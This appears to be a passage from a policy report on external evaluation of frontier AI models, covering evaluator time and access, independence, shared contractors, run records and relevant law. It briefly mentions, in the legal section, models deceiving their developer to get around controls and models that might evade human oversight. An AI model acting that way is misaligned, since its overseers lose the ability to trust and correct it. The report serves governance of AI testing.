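Developers often give evaluators too little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR had longer with Claude Opus 5.5 in 2026, but its ten business days were still only half of what the code suggests. With one to three weeks, evaluators can usually find only obvious problems, because they have little time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

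The three levels mainly describe access to the model, so an evaluator with full access to the model's internal activity may still know little about the sandbox, the shared services or who answers alerts. An evaluator who wants to judge the test-bed has to ask separately for access to it.

### Who should run the tests?

Developers, contractors and government institutes each have different advantages.

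| | Developer | Contractor | Government institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Complete | Whatever the developer grants | Whatever the developer grants, plus government knowledge of threats |
| **Independence** | Weak, because it tests its own product | Limited if the developer pays and can choose someone else | Stronger commercially, but open to political pressure |
| **Secrecy** | Decides what to publish | Contract may restrict publication | May withhold details for national security |
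| **Responsibility** | Its own tests and its choice of contractor | The environment it supplies | The tests it runs |

AISI argued in its early account that independent evaluators have more legitimacy because they have no conflict of interest in choosing which risks to test. It also considered the science too immature for an outside evaluator to certify a system as safe.

Brundage and colleagues found that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use private information. They propose four levels of assurance for audits. The lowest reflects today's best practice, and auditors could rule out serious deception by the developer only at the highest. The top two are not yet feasible, so even a good audit today depends partly on the developer's honesty.

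Payment is a particular problem for contractors, because they may lose a customer if they report bad news. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosing financial ties, limiting moves between auditing firms and developers, and urgently looking for other ways to pay evaluators. They also propose safe harbours, which would protect auditors and researchers from legal action if they acted in good faith and followed best practice. It is difficult to provide this protection while ensuring that people harmed by a test can still hold someone liable.

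Raftari proposes naming the responsible people before each test, but takes no position on who was legally liable for the incidents of 2026. The developer would appoint someone to be responsible for the programme, and the evaluator would appoint someone to be responsible for the environment. A security lead would have the authority to stop the run, and an incident lead would notify anyone affected. A victim would then know whom to contact, though a court might still need to decide who should pay.

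### When developers share a contractor

Irregular oversaw tests for four developers that disclosed incidents. It traced its customers' disclosures to the same problem in one evaluation scenario, according to a commentary in SC Media. Sharing a contractor makes simultaneous failures more likely, even if it doesn't make a fault more likely for each customer. If four separate contractors each had an independent 5 per cent chance of a serious fault, all four would have one about once in 160,000 cases (0.05⁴). If the four customers shared one environment with the same 5 per cent chance, a fault could affect all of them once in 20 cases.

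Sharing lets one customer's discovery protect the others, if the contractor tells them. Many contracts require the contractor to notify a customer only when that customer's own test causes an incident. The SC Media commentary argues that a contractor should also tell customers about any serious fault in an environment or shared service their tests used, even if it found the fault while working for someone else.

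To do this, the contractor needs to know which runs used the faulty environment. The commentary recommends recording these details for every run:

- the date and the version of the environment or harness;
- the network rules in force and the permitted targets;
- the model and its safeguards;
- whether other customers shared the environment;
- where to find the logs and other evidence.

Contracts should also give customers the right to have their past runs checked against a newly discovered fault. Without that right, smaller customers may not get this help, though large developers may. The contractor must keep the records past its usual deadline for deleting logs, because a fault may be discovered months after a run.

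### What the law requires

Most legal duties concern the developer and its models, not how a test-bed is built. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers their use of outside assessors. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Most kinds of reportable incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe. Another is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might therefore fall outside the definition.

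The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and to report serious incidents. Developers can use the code of practice to show that they comply. The code requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, but apart from the 20 business days, it doesn't define "appropriate" precisely. Charnock and colleagues designed their levels partly to fill that gap.

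OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company applies both sets of rules. Its risk process covers released models and, in some cases, models used internally that might get around human oversight. An unreleased model in a sandbox may therefore receive less attention under this process than a released one, even though the failures of July 2026 involved both released and unreleased models.

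Six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce it in court.

According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form their own safety standards body by early 2027. A common standard could spare contractors from negotiating different rules with each customer. But the companies would help write the rules for their own tests. Brundage and colleagues instead propose a non-profit body to supervise the auditors. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.
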